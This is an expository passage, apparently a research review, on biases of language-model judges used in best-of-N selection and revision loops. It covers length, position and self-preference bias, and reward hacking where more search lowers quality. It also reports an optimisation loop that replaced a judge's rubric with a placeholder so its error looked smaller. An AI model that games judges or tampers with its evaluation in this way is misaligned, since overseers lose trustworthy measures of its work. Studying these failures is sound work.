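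A cruder correction is to compare only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for a medical model that a Qwen judge had preferred to a rival on 52.8% of questions. When the two answers were within 20% of each other in length, the model won 48.1% of the time, so the apparent winner changed. With a Gemma judge, its win rate fell only slightly, from 58.8% to 56.9%.

For a single search, it's simpler to remove the variation in length before judging. Asking for a word count is not enough. In the summary study, the model that followed length targets best came within 10% of the target in 60% of its first drafts, and the worst did so in 7%. A program that counts words and sends drafts back for revision takes little effort, and when the drafts are equally long, a bias towards length has almost no effect on which one the judge picks.

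Formatting should be handled the same way. In Soumik's tests, four of five judges had a bias of 0.40 to 0.76 towards answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose with the same content. Two people who compared 30 such pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The bias cancels if a generator formats all its drafts alike, but if only three of eight replies to a request for advice use bullet points, those three start with a large advantage.

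### The order of the drafts

Position bias is a preference for whichever text is in a certain place in the prompt. Detecting it requires no human ratings, because swapping two drafts can't change which is better. If, in both orders, the judge picks the draft shown first, at least one verdict is wrong.

Zarei and colleagues tested this on the summaries of controlled length, with no option to call a tie. They also varied whether the original article came before or after the summaries:

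| Judge | Layout | Chose first slot both times | Chose second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% |
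| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Adding the last two columns gives the swap-flip rate, the share of pairs on which the winner changed with the order. It ranged from 24% to 53%. Random errors would make the two columns about equal, as they are in the last row. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. A slot preference measured with one prompt therefore may not hold for others.

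Independent random error alone cannot produce a flip rate above one half. If a judge picks the draft it prefers with probability $p$, independently in each order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a flip rate of 55.4% across four families of older open models, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability $q$ would flip with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which matches Gemma 2's rate when $q = 0.88$.

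Soumik, by contrast, found a position bias of at most 0.04 and calls it negligible, but that test used identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could avoid choosing. Two garage stories of similar quality are harder to judge, because the judge has to pick a winner and the difference is hard to see. GPT-5.2 reversed its verdict on 46% of creative-writing pairs, which suggests that better models haven't solved the problem.

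### Random, fixed and double orders

The standard correction is to run each comparison in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show algebraically why this works. If a judge picks a draft with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Let $a$ be the log-odds of choosing draft A on content alone, and let $b$ be what the judge adds for first place. Then

$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = a + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{A second}} = a - b.$$

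The average of the two is $a$, so the position bonus cancels out. With only one order, the user sees either the sum or the difference, and can't tell whether the judge strongly prefers the draft or its position.

Suppose draft A is better, and the judge picks it 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4. Their average, 0.9, is the judge's preference on content, equivalent to choosing A 71% of the time. With a random order, the judge is right 65% of the time. Randomising turns the position bias into noise, so the judge acts like a less accurate judge with no position bias.

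A fixed order does the most harm when the same kind of draft always appears in the same position. If the software always shows the original before the revision, or one model's drafts before another's, position bias consistently favors one side. In a knockout tournament that always lists the current winner first, a judge that favors the first position can keep a mediocre draft winning through every round.

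Showing drafts in a fixed order distorts a full round robin, even among eight independent drafts where the first is as likely to be the best as the eighth, because the same drafts get the advantage repeatedly. Suppose being shown first adds $b$ points to a draft's margin in each comparison and being shown second subtracts $b$. If the software always shows the earlier draft first, draft one gains $7b$ in total and draft eight loses $7b$. The standard deviation of these undeserved points across the eight drafts is $4.6b$. Randomising the order of each comparison reduces it to $2.6b$, because gains and losses partly cancel, and judging each pair in both orders reduces it to zero.

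For a single pair, the second call may add nothing. In the example, the judge picks A in both orders 36% of the time, and its two verdicts conflict 58% of the time. Settling the conflicts with a coin toss gives an accuracy of 65%, the same as a single call with a random order. The second call helps when a split verdict can count as half a win towards a total, or when the software can average the judge's probabilities from both orders.

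Letting the judge declare a tie did not fix position bias on its own. When Zarei and colleagues offered this option, inconsistency between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, if a tie in only one order counts as inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%.

They got better results when the judge compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Adding the analysis and the tie option cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% relative to judging by criterion alone. But much of the improvement consisted of ties. Depending on the setting, the judge called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Ties are less misleading than verdicts based on position, but they give a search little basis for choosing.

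### The order of the score options

When a judge scores one draft at a time, the order of the drafts can't bias it, but the order of the score descriptions in the prompt might. Many prompts describe what each score from 1 to 5 means and ask the judge to pick one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether a score's position in that list affects how often the judge picks it. They ran each item with ten orderings of the five descriptions, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time.

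On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last entry 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first entry more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. When a prompt asked for marks on several criteria together, changing the order of the criteria shifted one judge's average mark on a criterion by as much as 0.80 points out of five.

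In a best-of-N comparison, Xu and colleagues picked the top one of four candidates from different models for each request, using either a fixed order of descriptions or the ten balanced orders. The choice differed on 15% to 41% of requests. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its choice on 21% to 38%, so bias isn't the only cause. When candidates have nearly equal marks, a tiny shift can change the winner.

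Listing the possible scores in a fixed order shifts every draft's score in the same direction, so some of the effect cancels when drafts are compared. The remaining effect is probably that scores bunch together. If the judge favors the last score listed and that score is 5, more drafts get a 5 and the software picks among them at random. Averaging over different orders separates these drafts again. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten gave, while repeating the fixed order ten times gave 8%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

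In a single search, it makes sense to use the same few random orders for every draft, because giving each draft its own order would turn a shared shift in scores into differences between drafts. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, as with the instruction about length. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

### A judge's own text

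Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that judges may favour their own answers, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng connected this in 2024 to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Self-preference in the strict sense means favouring a text because the judge wrote it. A judge can also favour text from its model family (related models from the same developer) or text it finds predictable. The three preferences often occur together, because a model's own text is usually predictable to it, but they affect a search differently.

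The difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a strong model may be right to choose its own answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this with the verdicts of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test pairs. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality and $b$ is the judge's bonus for its own text, the bias is the extra share of wins that the bonus produces:

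$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta)\big].$$

Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The other models chose Qwen's answers slightly more often, 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Among smaller models, the measured self-preference was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

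A weak judge can get such a score without favouring itself. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but the model can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random. It picks its own answers 50% of the time, so the formula gives a bias of 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. Only the excess in the first case can be self-preference. On AlpacaEval's general requests, it looked like this:

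| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

In the Qwen models, the first column falls with size, as in the earlier study, but the excess rises. The smallest models were guessing, which had obscured a modest preference in the larger ones. Over 37,448 comparisons on all kinds of tasks, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to the same rival and still differ in quality, so part of the larger models' excess could reflect real differences in quality.

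Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared pairs of answers that two strong models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when the pair came from two other models. Of 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. The difference ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

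Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes general style preferences, but it probably misses some. If a judge prefers numbered lists and usually writes them, it will choose its own answers because of the lists, and a baseline made from other models' answers won't fully capture that. The negative scores are consistent with this, since a judge can also prefer features that its own writing lacks. Having the judge compare the answers on five separate qualities and taking the majority verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the most biased models.

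Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference without prose, so writing style could not affect the marks. They had ten recent models choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. The models then marked their own and one another's choices out of seven without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 gave its own choices 0.86 points more than others' on average, and Kimi K2.6 gave its own 1.09 more, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's choices highly. After controlling for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

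Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. The judge gave sets of ingredients an average mark of about 4.9 when the prompt described them as its own selections, compared with 4.5 when the prompt described them as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. The fix is to leave authorship out of the prompt, especially when a search compares a model's draft with someone else's revision of it.

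### Relatives and familiar text

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge saw text from a smaller or larger model in its own family and from the other families, but never its own text. The obvious method, comparing how a judge treats its own family's text with how it treats other text, mixes bias with differences in quality. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

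They therefore kept the model family that wrote the text fixed and changed the judge. Qwen text won 62.0% of its comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average under the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. The effect didn't shrink after allowing for people's verdicts on a subset of the pairs, so a real difference in quality is an unlikely explanation.

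Predictability explains more of the family effect. On average, judges assigned a probability of about 50% to the tokens in their relatives' answers and about 25% to those in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference in the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this result as descriptive, not causal, because predictable text might also be clearer. An experiment that varied predictability while keeping quality fixed would test whether predictability itself causes the effect.

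Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the judge's answers and the competing answers in the same lively style, leaving the content mostly unchanged. The self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 3.3 to 1.4. A good part of the judges' self-preference was apparently a preference for a style of writing.

### One author or several

When a model judges only its own drafts, a fixed bonus for its own writing usually doesn't change which draft wins. If the judge adds half a point to each draft, garage stories with scores of 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0 become 7.5, 8.0 and 8.5, and the same story wins, although its mark overstates how good it is. The bonus could still matter at the top of a coarse scale, where it pushes several drafts to full marks and creates ties.

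When a pool mixes drafts from different model families, the judge's self-preference bonus sometimes decides which draft wins. Suppose two generators are equally good, but one is from the judge's family and gets a bonus large enough to win 57% of single comparisons, close to the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found. With four drafts from each and normally distributed scores, that generator supplies the winner about 60% of the time, rising to about 64% with 32 drafts from each. This loses no quality while the generators are equally good, but if the other family's drafts are slightly better, the bonus can cancel their advantage and remove the benefit of adding a second model. A judge from a third family avoids direct self-preference, and a panel of judges from several families is another option.

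A bias toward predictable text is different because its effect on scores varies from draft to draft, even when one model wrote them all. In the garage example, the two stories that end with warm beer on the driveway are probably more predictable than the one about the lathe. If the judge is also the generator, it raises the scores of the drafts it was most likely to write. Raising the temperature or varying the prompt produces more unusual stories, but the judge then lowers their scores for being unusual.

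A judge's preference for predictable text probably has only a small effect on any one choice. In the regression from Awuni and colleagues, being one standard deviation more predictable than its opponent raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Those answers came from different models, and drafts from a single model likely differ less. But the effect grows with the number of drafts, as the effect of length does. If scores correlate with predictability at 0.25, the winner of 16 drafts is 0.44 standard deviations more predictable than average. Running every comparison in both orders doesn't reduce this bias, because the predictable draft has the same advantage in either position.

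## When more search makes the output worse

As the number of drafts grows, the winner's score can keep rising while its quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and they have repeatedly measured declines in quality. The bell-curve model doesn't predict these declines if the judge's scores correlate positively with quality. The expected gain in that model is $\rho\,\sigma\,m_N$, and $m_N$ rises with every extra draft, so the average winner keeps improving even though the judge's biases also have more effect.

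A more general formula covers these cases. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's drafts that score below a given draft, and let $q(u)$ be the average quality of drafts at that rank. The expected quality of the winner of $N$ drafts is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

Each extra draft shifts the weight towards $u = 1$. If $q(u)$ keeps rising up to $u = 1$, as it does in the bell-curve model, the winner keeps improving. The winner can get worse only if average quality falls as scores rise in some part of the ranking. A judge that is equally lenient towards all drafts can't cause this, because its leniency doesn't change the ranking.

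### Overshooting the readers' ideal

More search can make the output worse when readers like a feature in moderation and the judge prefers much more of it. Suppose the garage story's sentimentality is measured in standard deviations from the generator's average, with the readers' ideal at 1 and the judge's at 3. If readers' dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal, a single draft has an expected dissatisfaction of 2.0. When the judge picks the draft closest to its own ideal, expected dissatisfaction falls to about 0.5 with five drafts, because the chosen draft is usually near the readers' ideal. It rises back to about 2.0 with 64 drafts and reaches 4.0 with unlimited drafts.

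This is a one-question version of the model that Halder and Pehlevan solve. Their generator learns a linear rule from noisy data, and its guesses scatter around its best estimate. The judge scores each guess by its squared distance from the judge's own answer, which may be wrong. When the judge's rule is close to the truth, the error falls with every extra sample. When it is far enough off, the best number of samples under gentle selection is

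$$k = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{t_*}{t_*-t}, \text{ rounded up},$$

where $t$ is the temperature of the selection (a higher temperature favours top scores less strongly) and $t_*$ tends to rise with the judge's error. With a very wrong judge, the best number can be as low as two. If $t$ is above $t_*$, more samples always help.

In slides for the same work, Halder and Pehlevan give a condition that applies beyond linear rules. Strong selection can lower output quality if the worst outputs tend to have the scores furthest from average, in either direction.

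Halder and Pehlevan also tested the predictions on school mathematics problems, with Llama 3 8B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at an intermediate temperature. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature, so a better judge made it worthwhile to favour high-scoring answers more strongly. With a specialised model that checks each reasoning step, the error fell almost steadily as samples were added. The fitted curves imply that doubling the samples cut the error by about 12% for Llama and 4% for a small DeepSeek model. They describe the match with their theory as qualitative.

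### A rare flaw and a misread draft

A flaw that few drafts have can do more damage. Suppose a small share $f$ of the garage stories end on a profound-sounding but empty line. The judge scores these above all the others, and readers rate them 4. The other drafts follow the bell curve with an average rating of 6, a spread of one point and a within-prompt correlation of 0.7. The chance that none of the $N$ drafts has the flaw is $(1-f)^N$, so the winner's expected rating is

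$$4 + (1-f)^N\,(2 + 0.7\,m_N).$$

| Share of flawed drafts | Rating at N = 8 | Rating at N = 64 | Rating at N = 1,000 | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 | about 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | about 520 |

Quality peaks early, when only about 5% to 10% of searches contain a flawed draft. If one draft in 1,000 has the flaw, searching through more than about 750 drafts gives a worse result than taking the first one. A routine test of the judge could easily miss the flaw, because a sample of 500 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no flawed ones. Even if flawed drafts score five standard deviations above average, they lower the judge's correlation with quality only from 0.70 to 0.68.

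Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a similar curve for a generator with five possible outputs. The judge gives its highest score to a poor output that appears once in 200 draws. Expected quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, then falls towards 0.10 with more. In a second version, the judge overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and quality falls from the start. A test of the judge is more likely to catch this second error because the output is common.

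More search can make the output worse even when the judge's errors don't favour bad writing. Suppose the judge misreads one draft in 100 and gives it an enormous score whatever its quality. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve. With the same correlation of 0.7 on the other drafts, the winner's expected rating peaks at 7.1 with about 22 drafts. With more drafts it falls back to 6, because the winner is eventually almost always a misread draft of ordinary quality. Heavy-tailed errors that are unrelated to quality can therefore erase the gain from search, but they can't make the winner worse, on average, than a random draft.

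### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of outputs away from the generator's own. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the search makes each output, and averages this over the outputs that the search returns. For best-of-N, an output at rank $u$ becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times likelier, and the average of $\log u$ among winners is $-1/N$. The distance is therefore

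$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.64 for $N = 4$, 3.17 for $N = 64$ and 5.91 for $N = 1{,}000$, using natural logarithms. Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues with proving that the true distance never exceeds this. It can be smaller, for example when outputs tie.

The distance depends only on $N$, not on how good the judge is, but it limits how much worse the judge's overrating can get. If the judge's errors span a range of $M$ points, Wahi shows that moving a distance $d$ from the generator can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. For $N = 4$, the limit is $0.56M$. From $N = 20$ on, the limit exceeds $M$ and is uninformative, because the average error can't change by more than $M$ anyway.

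A method that moves further from the original model can do less harm if it moves away from the outputs that the judge overrates. Keeping the distance small doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that models trained with a penalty on this distance can still exploit heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

### Where the peak is

The best $N$ would be easier to find if quality changed direction at most once as $N$ grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem to this effect in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Under the theorem, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem allows quality to improve steadily.

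The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose good drafts are worth 1 and bad ones 0. Ranked from the judge's lowest score to its highest, the first 50% of drafts are bad, the next 49% good, the next 0.99% bad and the top 0.01% good. The expected quality of the draft the judge picks is 0.49 with one draft, 0.92 with seven, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000. It changes direction twice, which the theorem rules out. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if average quality has at most one peak or one dip along the judge's ranking. Many judges may meet this condition, but a user can't assume that theirs does.

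Small trials don't show whether a larger search will help either. Dorner and colleagues studied rejection sampling, a relative of best-of-N that draws answers until one scores above a threshold. They prove that accuracy measured up to a given budget is compatible with an eventual accuracy of either zero or 100%. If a higher score always means better odds of being right, accuracy can't fall, but it may stop rising just beyond the tested range.

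### Soft best-of-N

One way to avoid a decline is to draw fewer drafts. Another is to keep all of them but select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues use for this purpose, works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ drafts and score each one.
2. Convert each score to its percentile $u_i$ among the generator's drafts, so that one enormous score can't dominate.
3. Give draft $i$ the weight $e^{\lambda u_i}$.
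4. Pick one draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

With $\lambda = 0$ the method picks a draft completely at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. For example, with $\lambda = 5$ and four drafts at percentiles 0.999, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, it picks the top draft 58% of the time and the second 35%. Best-of-N would always pick the top draft, so this method returns it less often when it has a flaw that fools the judge, but also misses it 42% of the time when it really is the best.

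Khalaf and colleagues set $\lambda$ with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of drafts with both judge scores and trustworthy ratings. It finds the $\lambda$ at which higher-scoring drafts no longer tend to be better among the drafts the method would pick.

In their first experiment, the researchers had a small language model write 60,000 responses to a single prompt and treated a reward model's scores as true quality. They then corrupted a copy of those scores so that, in the top few per cent, a higher score meant lower quality. With 5% of the responses corrupted, tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% in true score, starting at around 50 samples. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a user of ordinary best-of-N could also avoid the decline in true score by stopping at the best $N$.

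In the second experiment, rather than planting a flaw, Khalaf and colleagues trained tiny reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate the preferences of a larger one. In some runs, they added 25% noise to the labels. The tiny models then selected among as many as 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the larger model's score for the winner rose and then fell with more search. Tuning either $\lambda$ or $N$ prevented the decline. When a tiny model's scores disagreed with the larger model's throughout, the best policy was to pick a response at random.

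### Pessimistic scoring

Soft best-of-N treats every high score with the same caution. Pessimistic scoring instead lowers the scores of unusual outputs, on which the reward model is more likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts well on text like its training examples and badly on unfamiliar text, so its prediction error is a measure of strangeness. If $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ and $\alpha(y)$ is the prediction error, both on a standardised scale, the method picks the response with the highest value of

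$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y).$$

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per problem, after training the second network only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy at the best $N$, followed by accuracy at $N = 512$:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
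| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. It didn't remove the decline entirely, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement on GSM8K as steady. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical response without the reward model would have worked better. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the benefit may come from favouring responses in the usual format.

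Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one from Huang and colleagues, which limits how far the selected outputs can drift from the generator's distribution. The earlier method prevented outputs from getting worse with more search, but it rarely beat ordinary best-of-N at its best $N$.

Pessimistic scoring looks less attractive for fiction because it penalises atypical drafts. That can help with school mathematics problems, where the typical answer is often right. In fiction, it would favour predictable stories, such as a garage story that ends with warm beer on the driveway, over the unusual drafts that make search worthwhile. No one seems to have tested whether readers think it improves stories.

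### Judges of open-ended answers

All the declines measured in these selection experiments come from problems with checkable answers or from tests in which one reward model stands in for human opinion. The closest test on open-ended answers found no decline. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two language models judged answers to medical and scientific questions, and a larger model graded the winners. The winners beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. The bell-curve formula predicts a gain proportional to $m_N$, which would rise from 7.8 to 16.4, so there is no sign of the gain falling below the prediction as the number of answers grows.

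This is evidence that moderate search can be safe, but the conditions were favourable. The judges and the grader both used lists of what a good answer to each question should contain, which users rarely have. The grader was also a model, so any flaw missed by both it and the judge would have counted as quality. Forty answers are also too few to reliably expose a very rare flaw. If one answer in 1,000 had the flaw, only about 4% of searches would include such an answer.

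Prompted judges give coarse marks, which makes them poor at picking winners but may also protect them from over-optimisation. If a judge gives 10% of drafts the top mark, then with more than about 30 drafts the winner is almost always a random pick from that 10%. Searching more drafts can't push the choice towards stranger ones, so quality levels off instead of falling.

The judge's prompt can affect how inflated a winner's score is. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges choose among 16 programs per problem and used unit tests to check which worked. Two Qwen judges overrated the programs they selected, even under strict instructions. A one-word change in the prompt moved Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Inflated scores alone don't mean that the chosen programs got worse.

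### Repeated revision

Revision optimizes against the judge differently from best-of-N because the generator sees the judge's criticism. In each round, the generator rewrites the text to address that criticism. The text can move far from anything the generator would have written without feedback, and the $\log N$ formula for best-of-N no longer limits the distance.

The best-known experiment is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). Over five rounds, a language model rewrote 23 human-written college application essays using feedback from the same model acting as judge. Three human annotators then scored each version without seeing any other version of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the annotators' scores lagged behind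 and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only qualities that kept improving according to both. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the annotators' scores were rising by the end.

A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which was given each essay on its own, gave marks close to the annotators'. The inflation therefore seems to come from the judge taking part in the conversation. It was worst when the author and judge were given the same history of earlier drafts and feedback. When they were given different amounts, the gap between the judge and the annotators was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays are too few to rule out a moderate gap. Having a fresh copy of the judge mark each version without the conversation is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

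This makes it hard to learn much from loops whose results are scored only by their own judge. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a writer model revised stories on the advice of an editor model. The editor's average score rose quickly and then more slowly, reaching about 90% with two of the editor models.

Human ratings of document revision are mixed. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) had models make ten batches of five edits to a document, and annotators compared the results with the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted, which lowered its ratings. GPT-4o made more mistakes but changed less, and its improvements were more consistent. The edits were deliberately chosen to differ from earlier ones, which probably made the drift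 worse than in ordinary revision.

Checking each revision before accepting it seems to help. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept rewriting its answers without a check made them wordier, and the ninth revision beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge had to approve each change, the first revision beat the original in 94% of comparisons and the fourth beat it in all of them. These rates are high partly because the method keeps only revisions that a judge already prefers. The type of feedback matters too. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that after a few turns, vague requests for improvement often stopped helping or made the text worse, while specific requests still had their intended effect.

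A single round of revision with specific advice can work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge chose up to three improvements from a fixed list of eight and wrote feedback on them. One revision raised the average grade in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the judge read the grading criteria before choosing the improvements, so an ordinary user would probably see smaller gains.

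Some loops revise a prompt used for many later outputs, so a revision that exploits a weakness in the judge can affect all of them. Wahi describes a revised prompt that led a model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary when explaining its findings. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

The fault can also lie in the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop meant to bring a judge's marks for code closer to reference scores. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning marks. The software then filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the placeholder prompt as its best version.

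## What best-of-N has achieved on writing, advice and professional work

How much best-of-N appears to help depends on who scores the winning text. Some researchers ask people, some use a second language model, and some report the marks of the judge that made the selection. In the bell-curve model, one formula covers all of them. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the scorer's among drafts for the same prompt. On the scorer's scale, the winner of $N$ drafts then exceeds a random draft by an average of

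$$\kappa\, m_N$$

standard deviations.

If the judge's scores are used both to pick the best draft and to measure the result, $\kappa$ is 1 and the measurement is circular. With eight drafts, the measured gain is always 1.42, even if the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with readers' ratings and the gain in those ratings is only 0.43.

A second model usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.7 with readers' ratings. If its errors were unrelated to the judge's, $\kappa$ would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the measured gain would be 0.30. But if both models overrate the same things, such as closing lines that sound profound, $\kappa$ could be 0.6 and the measured gain 0.85, twice the gain readers see. Developers train language models on overlapping data, so the second model probably shares some of the judge's errors.

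### Marks from the judge that made the choice

*When Life Gives You Samples* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025), a study of search in seven languages, includes an example of circular scoring. The study drew five responses per request from Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and compared the best and worst of the five with the greedy response. On open-ended requests, the same reward model picked the best response and scored it. In English, the best response scored 39% above the greedy one and the worst scored 51% below it. In the other languages, the best scored 56% above and the worst 65% below.

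They present these numbers as the room for improvement under ideal selection, which is reasonable for their mathematics problems, where answers are scored as right or wrong. For open-ended requests, the numbers are weak evidence of what readers would gain, because the best of five would score well above average even if the scores were random. The percentages also depend on the zero point of the reward model's scale. If the greedy response scores 1.0 and the best one 1.4, the gain is 40%, but adding one point to every score cuts it to 20% without changing which response is better.

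Motwani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write stories that scored well on a fixed list of criteria. The judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but when GPT-5.2 compared the stories with the untrained model's, the results did not consistently improve as training went on. Training optimizes against a judge much more strongly than choosing the best of eight drafts does, so best-of-N should produce a smaller gap between the judge's scores and an outside assessment.

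### Twenty edits and nine professional writers

The best human evidence for selection in writing comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction or product marketing. An editing model then produced 20 revised versions of each draft. It had learned from professional writers' edits to find and replace weak phrases such as clichés. A small reward model that the researchers had trained on such edits scored every version.

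Nine professional writers, recruited through creative-writing programmes, then ranked three texts: the first draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest score. Three of them ranked each set. The results were:

| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

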